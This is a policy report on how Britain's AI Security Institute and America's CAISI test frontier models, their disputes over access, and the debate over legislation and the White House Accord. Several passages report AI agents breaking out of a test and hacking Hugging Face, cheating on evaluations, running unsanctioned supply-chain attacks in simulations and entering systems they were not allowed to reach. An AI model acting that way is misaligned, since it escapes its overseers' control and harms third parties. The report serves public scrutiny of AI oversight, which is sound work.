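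Some of the differences are deliberate. AISI switched off the safeguards when it tested OpenAI's latest models on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network so far. Unlike in a typical exercise, the network's designers had not planted a route for an attacker, and the network had been through a security review. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved it. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the results do not describe the models as the public uses them, with safeguards on.

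A model can also become more capable after release without any change to the model itself. Its developer or customers can connect it to new software, give it better instructions, run many copies together or give it a larger computing budget. In the July incident, for example, some agents used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. A test of one agent working alone would not have measured what the agents could do together.

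*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a successful test as showing the minimum a model can do, but a model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested.

AISI replies that testing should continue after release. It published its Zero Energy report on 1 December 2026, three months after GPT-6 Astra became public. Retesting can correct an earlier underestimate, but it may do so only after criminals have had access to the model.

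### Can AISI judge the companies it depends on?

AISI needs developers' cooperation, so it has a reason to avoid upsetting them. It also hires from them, including leaders from DeepMind in its first few months. A tester who hopes to return to industry might be reluctant to embarrass a future employer, and one who used to work for a developer may share its assumptions about which risks matter.

*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as "treading a delicate path" as calls grow for regulation, including a separate regulator. Cavanaugh and Camilleri are more worried about access than bias. They call AISI "highly effective" but argue that it can no longer take its privileged access for granted. They want it to do more work that does not depend on seeing models early, such as helping private British testing firms become trusted providers.

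AISI's dependence on developers for access has already limited what it can find out. In its cheating study, AISI could not examine how GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 reasoned about cheating because it lacked full access to their reasoning. This was a significant gap because GPT-5.4 had the highest rate of attempted cheating in the study. In its later investigation of the July incident, AISI had full access to the reasoning of every model, including GPT-5.5.

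AISI wrote in December 2025 that developers continued to give it access because its evaluations were "rigorous, reproducible and grounded in real‑world risk". It has also argued that state evaluators can use national security information that private testers lack. Few people outside the leading companies have worked on frontier models, so a ban on hiring from those companies would probably make the tests worse. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count it among AISI's achievements that it has attracted such people while paying less than companies do.

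AISI's published work is the best evidence that it isn't afraid of losing access to companies' models. In September 2026, less than four weeks after OpenAI launched its flagship model, the institute published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). The next month it published similarly unflattering findings about Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI and Anthropic had shared transcripts and discussed their findings, but published separate accounts and disagreed about part of the explanation.

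Readers cannot tell from published reports what AISI chose to leave out. AISI could address much of this concern by listing every model it tests, what access it received and whether it was able to finish testing.

The institute is also taking on work that could bring it closer to the industry. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes that the institute develop technical standards with frontier developers, and states that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". Developers should be involved because they know which safety practices are workable. But AISI may later have to judge the same companies' practices against standards they helped to write.

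## Why does the UK not require testing by law?

British governments have relied on companies' consent because it let them start testing quickly, and because they feared that a legal duty would discourage AI companies from investing in Britain and releasing their models there. In 2024 Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but it had not introduced an AI bill by early December 2026. AISI lost early access to some American models in September 2026. The government then proposed new powers over AI in a cyber-security bill, and a Commons committee called for much broader legislation.

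### Existing regulators and five principles

The white paper of March 2023 left AI to the regulators Britain already had. The financial regulator would deal with a bank's use of AI, for example, and the medicines regulator with software that diagnoses patients. *Governance of AI*, a 2024 report by the Commons science committee, lists the principles they were to apply:

- safety, security and robustness
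- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a decision and get a remedy

The principles gave regulators no new powers. The government wanted to avoid "unnecessary blanket rules", a phrase from the policy quoted in *AI Governance*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin. A single rule for all AI would have burdened harmless products, such as spam filters, to control risky ones.

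Like American sector rules, this approach left no regulator responsible for a frontier model before a bank or hospital adopted it. The government tried to fill that gap with AISI and companies' own safety policies. The government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, prepared for the Bletchley summit, described possible safety practices but left companies to judge which applied to them.

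Viscount Camrose, then a minister responsible for AI, later accepted that the white paper's tone had perhaps stressed innovation at the expense of safety, but denied that its content had. In evidence published by UK Parliament, he told a committee that much of the government's effort since the white paper had gone into building the institute and holding the summit. The government had therefore moved towards safety by spending money and hiring experts instead of legislating.

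MPs and peers have also criticised the regulators' side of this model. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, calls the law on AI "patchy and confused" and notes that no single body co-ordinates the regulators. It also finds that large developers can too easily pass legal liability to the businesses that use their systems. A recruitment firm, for instance, might have to answer for a biased model it did not build and cannot inspect.

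### The reasons for relying on consent

Without legislation, ministers could open AISI quickly, and they did not have to define a frontier model in law while the technology was changing. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), explains that experts also disagree about which risks are real, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. A law that fixed particular tests in 2023 would probably have needed rewriting by 2026. But Parliament could have created a general duty to provide access and let ministers update the details by regulation, so this is mainly an argument against a rigid law.

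Voluntary testing may also help AISI learn more. Companies may speak more freely to researchers than to inspectors who can fine them, and specialists may prefer research to enforcement. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, from the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argues that AISI should be an independent technical body, not a regulator. The UK could still pass a testing law and have a separate regulator enforce it while AISI did the technical work. The paper itself discusses a narrow bill on AI safety.

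Another reason is that ministers do not want rules to delay the economic growth AI could bring. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites estimates from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that AI could raise annual growth in British labour productivity by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points over the next decade. At the top of that range, the economy would be up to £400 billion larger after ten years.

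The committee uses the same figures to argue for more regulation, because it thinks people and businesses will not adopt AI they do not trust. Narayan, the AI minister, also said in evidence published by UK Parliament that the country would benefit from AI only if people adopted it with trust. He and the committee disagree mainly about whether trust requires new laws.

Ministers also fear that developers would respond to a British testing law by launching elsewhere first. Britain is a much smaller market than the United States or the European Union, so a company would lose less by delaying a British launch. The Business Secretary rejected a testing law for this reason in December 2026. The fear is reasonable, but ministers are assuming that voluntary testing keeps models available to British testers, and it has not always done so.

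### The law that Labour promised

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. The new government set out its plans for Parliament in the King's Speech later that month. On AI, it said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and it did not name a bill.

In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a law would make the developers' voluntary commitments binding and give AISI more independence from ministers. Press reports described a short bill that would have required companies to hand over models for AISI to test. This would largely have written AISI's existing practice into law.

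The government put the bill off in 2025. According to press reports, ministers wanted to align with the new Trump administration and worried that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. By June they were considering a larger bill that would also cover copyright, which meant a further delay of at least a year. Copyright had divided the technology and creative industries, so including it made the safety rules harder to pass.

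The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained no AI bill. The Regulating for Growth Bill, which some accounts mistake for the promised law, is about how regulation can support economic growth and does not put binding safety duties on frontier developers. The confusion is understandable because Britain regulates AI through existing regulators, and changes to their work can affect AI companies.

Pressure for a law grew after the King's Speech. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough and what companies had to report after such an incident.

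Onwurah also asked about the government's closeness to developers. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while continuing to chair ARIA, a public body that funds research. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest. Clifford's two roles make it harder for ministers to present the decision not to legislate as independent of the industry, though they do not show that Anthropic influenced it.

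### When AISI did not get access

In May 2024 the science committee raised concerns about reports that AISI could not test some developers' models before release, even though companies had agreed to this testing at Bletchley. Rowe's *MPs on AI* notes that the committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access. The committee still supported working through existing regulators, but its chair at the time, Greg Clark, told Computer Weekly that the government should "stand ready to legislate quickly" if those regulators lacked the powers they needed.

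The known cases differ in cause and seriousness:

| Date | Models | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| By May 2024 | Models from unnamed developers | AISI reportedly could not test them before release |
| June 2026 | Anthropic's most advanced models | The US banned foreign access, and Downing Street sought an exemption |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | AISI published a study of cheating without full access to their reasoning |
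| Early September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic released it without submitting it to AISI |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | AISI could not finish some tests before launch |
| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | The companies launched them amid a White House request to keep new models from AISI |

The June ban affected Britain as a whole. Ingham (2026) reports in *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* that the US government cited security risks. AISI was running tests on Anthropic's Mythos 5 by late July, so any effect on the institute was probably brief. But the ban showed that Washington could cut off British users whether or not a developer wanted to co-operate.

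Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model to bypass AISI's pre-release testing, according to both *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) and *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). This was a significant loss because tests of earlier Mythos models had produced some of the institute's best-known findings.

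AISI also had good reason to test this model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, describes its cyber abilities as the strongest of any model the company had released. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Partly because of incidents in cyber tests, the company had also raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low".

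Anthropic released the same model to the public as Claude Fable 5.1, with stricter safeguards. AISI could therefore examine Fable 5.1 after its launch, but not the more permissive Mythos version, which would best show the model's capabilities. METR tested the model's ability to speed up AI research, which gave Anthropic an outside opinion on that risk but did not replace AISI's work on cyber attacks and weapons.

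### What the White House asked for

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber-security. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day.

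A senior American official told Politico that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. The official said the US had made the same request for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". But AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its launch on 3 September. Either the policy was newer than the official suggested, or it had previously left AISI time to test a model after the Americans had finished.

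Anthropic appears to have complied with the request. When it announced Mythos 5.1, it said it was working with the US government to give more foreign partners access. OpenAI declined to comment. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the request affected the models the two companies had launched on 22 September, but neither company confirmed this to him.

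The US later reversed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, cites an 11 October Telegraph report that developers could again give AISI early access. That was 17 days after Politico's story, which matches the figure usually given for how long AISI was shut out. The loss of access lasted longer in Anthropic's case, because the company had withheld Mythos 5.1 more than two weeks before Politico's story.

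The British government announced the recovery on 12 October without mentioning the dispute. The Cabinet Office wrote only that new evaluations followed "work with leading AI developers and the US Government". Narayan gave Parliament more detail, describing talks at a meeting of AI developers hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland, and at the United Nations in New York. He said the talks were meant to "retain" AISI's access to the most powerful models before release, although AISI had partly lost that access.

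Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The reported White House request went to OpenAI and Anthropic, so a test of a Google model does not show that AISI had regained access to those companies' models. The Telegraph's report is better evidence that the restriction had ended. By 1 December AISI had also published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, although this does not prove that AISI received the model before its November release.

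Diplomacy restored the access that developers had been giving Britain voluntarily, and did so faster than a new law could have. But Britain had to involve ministers and even the King, and the US could make the same request again.

### The October turn towards legislation

Narayan had kept open the option of legislating before access returned. In a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, Narayan (2026) wrote that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He made a firmer promise in a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, saying "We will legislate wherever necessary", but insisted that the government would not rely on law alone.

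The other measures included work on verification, which means checking a developer's claims about how it built or ran a model. Narayan told Parliament that the government would explore whether British expertise in computer hardware could help. If such methods worked, officials might not have to rely on a company's own account of, for example, how much computing power it had used in training. They would still need consent or a legal power to carry out the checks.

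The government submitted its amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 19 October. The bill updates 2018 rules that require essential services to protect their computer systems. It also lets regulators designate a company as a critical supplier if a failure there could seriously disrupt such a service.

Smith, who opposes the amendment, says it could apply to AI developers through this part of the bill. If an energy company or data centre uses an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, even if that developer is based abroad. The amendment could also cover open-weight models. On her reading, the government could inspect developers, order them to test their models, test their platforms itself, and impose sanctions on developers that refused.

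The government presents the amendment more modestly, as a way to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI-related cyber attacks and from AI systems that escape human control. Telecompaper describes the aim as understanding how AI cyber incidents happen and preventing them from recurring. It also reports plans to share information abroad only with partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the United States. The two accounts are compatible, since ministers can take wide powers even when their purpose is limited.

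Even on Smith's broad reading, the amendment is not a general law on pre-deployment evaluation. It covers a developer only if essential services use its models, and those services would normally start using a model only after its release. The government could then inspect a model that hospitals already relied on, and might be able to demand tests of the developer's next one. A new developer with no such customers could release its first model without falling under the bill.

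Many developers could still be covered, because each leading model will probably be used by at least one British energy company or data centre. Whether a developer was covered would depend largely on how important its model was to the service. The case for covering a developer would be stronger if an electricity network used its model to control equipment than if the network used it to draft emails.

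Penalties could also be heavy. As introduced in November 2025, the bill allowed fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, for the most serious breaches of its security duties. If the same scale applied to AI developers, one with a turnover of £20 billion could be fined up to £800 million. Collecting a fine from a foreign company with few assets in Britain would be harder, so Britain's influence would depend partly on how much the company valued British customers.

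Smith's complaint about scrutiny is persuasive. The government introduced the amendment in the House of Lords at the last main stage for changing the bill, and she expected the debate on 26 October to be the only real chance to examine it. Only a week before tabling it, Narayan had told MPs he was still considering how to strengthen the bill. The Commons must also agree to any change made in the Lords, but MPs usually have little time to debate it. The promised consultation on secondary legislation would give companies a say in the details, but only after Parliament had agreed to the powers.

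### The ten gaps that MPs found

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began its inquiry with a hearing on 13 October. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described the safety concerns that had led them to leave. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then responded to their evidence, followed by AISI and government officials. Byrne, a Labour MP, said afterwards that companies should not be free to "unleash dangers they cannot control", according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

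The committee's report of 18 November, *Guardrails for growth*, identifies ten gaps in the British framework. Seven of the committee's 11 members belong to the governing party, so the criticism did not come only from the opposition.

| Gap | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risks | Testers can measure an ability, but nobody has set the level at which it becomes unacceptable |
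| No statutory power to get access to models | AISI needs the developer's consent |
| No independent verification of safety claims | The public may have to rely on a company's own account |
| Weak controls on training, containment and internal use | A model can cause harm before its release, as the Hugging Face attack showed |
| No requirement for safety evidence before release | A developer does not have to prove that a model is safe enough |
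| No mandatory incident reporting | The government may not hear about a dangerous failure |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Ministers can only ask a developer to stop |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Nobody can recall an open-weight model |
| Inadequate liability and redress | People harmed by AI may struggle to get compensation |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Employees may fear reporting a danger |

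A testing law alone would close only some of these gaps. Suppose Parliament gave AISI a right to test every frontier model, and AISI found that one could help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer could still release it unless there were also agreed risk thresholds and a power to stop deployment. In September, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported that peers had also called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems.

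The committee argues for a regulator separate from AISI, to protect the voluntary co-operation and expert staff on which AISI's work has depended. It also believes that a government that answers to Parliament should decide how much risk is acceptable. AISI could then report what a model can do, while the regulator enforced the limits ministers had set. This would let AISI remain a research body, as the Tony Blair Institute also wanted.

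Separating the regulator from AISI would have drawbacks. The regulator would need enough technical staff to understand AISI's findings, and it would compete with AISI and the companies for the same small group of specialists. Developers might also be less open with AISI if they knew its results could lead to a fine or a ban. Parliament could reduce that problem by requiring developers to provide access to their models, but it is harder to compel frank advice about how to test them.

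The committee thinks one law would not be enough and suggests combining targeted regulation with a general duty on developers to prevent harm, new digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention on AI safety. It hopes Britain can use its G20 presidency in 2027 to secure the convention. The government has not yet produced the short bill it promised in 2024, and ministers would need to decide which parts of this much larger programme to do first.

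### Would a testing law have kept AISI's access?

A British testing law would have helped most when developers refused to co-operate, as some reportedly did in 2024, because companies that wanted British customers would have had a reason to comply.

The same law would have been less useful in September 2026, when the obstacle was a request from the developers' own government. Anthropic would probably have delayed its British launch rather than disappoint the White House. AISI would then have tested the model before British customers could use it, but possibly after its release in the United States. Criminals using the model elsewhere could still have attacked British hospitals.

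A testing law would be even harder to enforce for open-weight models. A Chinese developer with no British business could publish a model without testing it, and anyone in Britain could download it. Narayan gave this as one reason to work through the G20, arguing that no country can isolate itself from openly distributed models. A British law could still control how essential services use such models.

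These limits support the government's view that Britain cannot secure access by legislation alone, but they do not show that voluntary access is enough. A statutory duty would give developers a clear legal reason to involve AISI and make it harder for a company to withdraw quietly. It could also require developers to report incidents in Britain, which does not depend on AISI seeing a model first.

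The government's reply so far has been mixed. Narayan promised to legislate where necessary, and ministers proposed powers through the cyber bill. But on 6 December, less than three weeks after the committee called for statutory access, the Business Secretary rejected a law on independent testing. These positions are compatible if ministers want powers to protect essential services but no general duty on developers. By convention, the government should give the committee a full written response by 18 January 2027, two months after its report.

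## Does the United States test frontier models too?

The US government tests frontier models through CAISI, which had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Like AISI, CAISI needs the developer's consent. The two institutes have tested models together since 2024. However, CAISI also has a commercial mission, which AISI lacks, and publishes less of what it finds. In September 2026, six American companies separately promised President Trump to bring in outside auditors, but these promises are not legally binding.

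### From safety institute to standards center

CAISI began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Its parent agency, NIST, develops technical standards and measurement methods and does not regulate AI companies. NIST's early announcements describe draft guidance to help developers assess and reduce risks, and plans for an international network of safety institutes. The institute announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

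Howard Lutnick, President Trump's Commerce Secretary, renamed the institute CAISI and changed its mission in June 2025. He complained that national security had been a pretext for censorship and regulation. He still wanted CAISI to test for dangers in cyber-security, biology and chemistry, which AISI also studies. But he added two tasks more related to competition: assessing foreign rivals' AI systems and protecting American companies from burdensome foreign rules.

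No act of Congress establishes CAISI or gives it powers over developers. The centre relies on NIST's general research authority and the Commerce Secretary's instructions, so a later secretary could redirect or close it without asking Congress. A draft bill in June 2026 would have established it in statute, but the FRONTIER Act that followed does not.

AISI appears to have much more money of its own than CAISI. AISI now has £66 million a year, while Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on the new American institute in 2024, a figure that may be out of date. AISI also employs more than 100 technical staff directly. But CAISI can bring in evaluators from across the government through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists in AI and national security, so its own budget and headcount understate what the US government can put into a test.

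### Agreements with developers

CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. The agreements cover tests before release, further assessment afterwards and joint research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and the president's AI action plan. Including Anthropic and OpenAI, it now had agreements with five major developers.

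Developers often provide CAISI with models that have reduced or no safeguards, much like the "helpful-only" versions that AISI asks for. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which could matter if, for example, the correct answer to a weapons question is secret and a tester without clearance could not tell whether the model was right.

The published terms are about as loose as those in AISI's memoranda. NIST describes the agreements as supporting "voluntary product improvements", and its announcement sets no minimum testing time and gives no power to delay a launch. The Biden-era requirement to report test results was legally binding, but it ended in January 2025.

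American developers may still find CAISI harder to refuse than AISI. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which controls exports of advanced chips and has tried to control exports of model weights, so developers have good reason to stay on good terms with it. But the department also wants American AI companies to win customers abroad. CAISI is the industry's main point of contact in the federal government, and it could come under pressure to play down a finding that would hurt sales. AISI faces similar pressure because it depends on developers for access.

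### What CAISI has published

CAISI has made only some of its evaluations public. Some secrecy is unavoidable because some of the models were unreleased when CAISI tested them. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent became public largely because OpenAI described the weaknesses and its fixes for them.

CAISI has been more open about Chinese models. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AISI would want to test for this too, but CAISI also measured how often the models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives, which has little to do with whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

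### Joint tests with Britain

The two governments agreed in an April 2024 memorandum to work towards common testing methods, share information and explore staff exchanges. Their institutes then tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the results that November and December. The tests covered biology, cyber-security and software development. The American team found that o1 solved 45% of 40 public cyber challenges, against 35% for the best earlier model it tested. These early tests were fairly small, so the gap amounts to only four challenges.

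In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released it on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The results appeared on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), so other governments and companies had a few days' warning before anyone could download the model.

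The evaluators used two cyber tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can turn each of 41 known weaknesses in V8, the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser, into a working attack. The model gets credit for intermediate stages, such as making the program crash, and the last stage is running the attacker's own code on the target. The other test was The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

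| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (earlier Chinese open model) | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Weaknesses that led to running the attacker's code | 0 of 41 | Not given | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Full completions of The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | Not given | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

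The clearest sign of a gap is the result for running the attacker's code, because a difference between none of 41 and about half is very unlikely to be due to chance. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which had averaged 16 steps with the same token limit. Opus 4.6 came out about five months earlier, which fits AISI's estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks.

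UK AISI and CAISI also placed the models on a common scale of cyber ability, where a 400-point increase means ten times the odds of solving a task. For example, a model with a 50% chance of success would have a 91% chance if its score rose by 400 points. Kimi K3's position is less certain than the other models' because it is based on ExploitBench alone. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the evaluators could run.

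The practical gap for an attacker may be smaller than these scores suggest. The institutes tested the closed American models with safeguards switched off, but the public gets them with safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so a criminal might prefer it to a stronger model that often refuses.

The assessment gave defenders information but could not stop the release. Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

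### How far British access depends on Washington

For the institutes' joint assessment of Kimi K3, AISI supplied its attack simulation and CAISI produced the charts comparing American and Chinese models. But each institute has its own agreements with developers, so an invitation to CAISI does not automatically include AISI.

Even the test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, relied on American cooperation. The evaluators needed versions of the best American models without their usual safeguards, which Britain could not have obtained from the public products. AISI could have tested Kimi K3 alone, but it would have struggled to show how far the model was behind the American ones.

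Cooperation does not guarantee Britain continued access, as the White House's request to developers showed two months after the joint assessment. Britain has some influence because CAISI finds AISI's specialised tests and experienced staff useful, but American officials can manage without AISI more easily than AISI can without American models.

The partnership also affects how other countries see AISI. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) describes Washington and Beijing arguing that week over whose models other countries should use. President Xi had just promoted a new Chinese-led organisation for AI cooperation, which many saw as a rival to American efforts. A report that ranks American models above a Chinese one helps the United States, and a British co-author makes it more credible abroad. The cyber results look sound, but this gives AISI a reason to publish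 its own tests of American models too, as it has done with Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The executives were Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Sundar Pichai (Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Jensen Huang (the chip maker Nvidia), Greg Brockman (OpenAI) and Elon Musk (xAI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a two-page document that creates no new regulatory requirements.

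As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*, the administration uses "super intelligence" here as its name for AI in general, although the term usually means AI far beyond human ability. Trump signed an executive order on the same day telling federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence". The Accord's promises concern frontier models that already exist.

The signing came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases of AI agents reaching systems they were not supposed to access. OpenAI had also confirmed that its agents had accessed the websites of two federal bodies, including the Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI (Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*).

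*Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026) quotes the accord, in which the signatories accept that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and promise four layers of controls and audits. The companies set dates for these when they met the president's AI task force on 3 December.

| Layer | What the company promises | Date |
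|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent it from getting into systems in unintended ways | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
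| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other layers and make sure the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Some of these commitments are less firm than they first appear. The companies will only "aim" to hold the board meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract, a month before it must have any minimum standards for the auditor to check.

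The companies also decide what those standards contain. Tom Wheeler, a former FCC chairman, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the Accord leaves developers free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Two companies could both report passing an audit after promising very different things. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set common standards, which might reduce this problem.

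The Accord provides no penalty for a company that breaks its word. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Görgen objects that no public authority receives the audit reports or can impose sanctions. The FTC or a state attorney general might argue that a company deceived its customers by advertising its audits and then skipping them, but officials could not use the Accord itself to order an audit.

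Political pressure could still make companies comply. They made the promises publicly to a president whose government buys their products and controls their exports, and breaking those promises would strengthen the case for a law. The signatories accept that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms less generously as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

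None of the four layers involves CAISI or any other government tester. The Accord's signatories also differ from CAISI's partners. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but did not sign the Accord. Meta and Nvidia signed the Accord but are not among the five developers whose CAISI agreements had been announced by May 2026.

The task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may propose something firmer. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that it adopted its charter on 15 October 2026, starting a 120-day period that runs until mid-February 2027. It has commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cyber-security, biosecurity, control of models and accountability for them.

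### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than the Accord requires by letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators can see how a developer trains and uses its models, which a tester who receives a finished model shortly before launch cannot easily do. Anthropic described its arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI described its own in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

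| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who is inside | Six staff from METR, with access similar to an employee's | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each within an agreed scope |
| Who may publish | METR, and Anthropic cannot veto its reports | Each evaluator, independently |
| What the company may remove | Narrow redactions | Confidential information |

OpenAI's arrangement brings in a wider range of expertise, while Anthropic's gives one evaluator, METR, broader access. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish. OpenAI can also ask an evaluator to delay publication, which could give the company time to fix a weakness, but a delay past launch would make the report less useful to customers deciding whether to use the model.

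The right to redact could matter more than the right to publish. If an evaluator found that a safeguard failed because of a training mistake, the company could fairly remove technical details that would help someone copy the attack or the model. But if it also removed the failure rate, readers could not judge how serious the problem was. "Confidential information" could cover much of what happens inside a developer, so how much readers learn depends heavily on how narrowly OpenAI applies the term.

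Companies have secrets to protect, and attackers target evaluators. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for publicly available models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. An attacker who broke into an evaluator with employee-like access to Anthropic could find much more.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison fits the daily work, but bank examiners represent a government agency with legal powers over the bank, while METR is a private non-profit with no such powers. METR does have substantial funding, and in August 2026 it reported around $71 million in new commitments over six months. Neither company's arrangement creates a duty to share the evaluators' findings with CAISI or AISI.

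### How real is the national difference?

The two institutes have almost the same legal authority. Neither can block a release or require a developer to hand over a model. The US government has more influence over American companies through its other powers, but Congress has not given CAISI a right to test their models.

AISI had tested more than 30 systems by December 2025, and CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. These figures do not show which institute does more testing, because one system can go through several evaluations. AISI's known budget and in-house staff are larger, while CAISI has easier access to classified work and to specialists elsewhere in government.

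A more important difference is what the two bodies publish. AISI has released long-term trends, much of its software, unflattering results about named American models, and a report on its own July incident. It does not publish everything, but outsiders can learn much more from its published work than from CAISI's about how quickly American frontier models are becoming dangerous.

The two institutes also have different missions. Both look for many of the same cyber and biological dangers, but CAISI is also supposed to help American companies and track foreign competition. AISI puts more effort into public concerns such as emotional reliance on chatbots and whether people can keep control of AI agents. These priorities affect what each institute publishes, even when both run similar tests on a model.

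## Who could stop the release of a dangerous model?

Only the developer can be sure of stopping a dangerous model's release. The US government has no clear legal power to block a launch, but in June 2026 its orders led Anthropic to withdraw two models, and it persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of another. The British government can only ask a developer to wait, and it is not known to have delayed a launch.

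In a hypothetical case set in December 2026, an American company plans to launch a closed model in a week. An evaluator then finds that the model can break into a well-defended corporate network and take it over without human help. The company believes its safeguards will stop criminals from using this ability and wants to launch on schedule.

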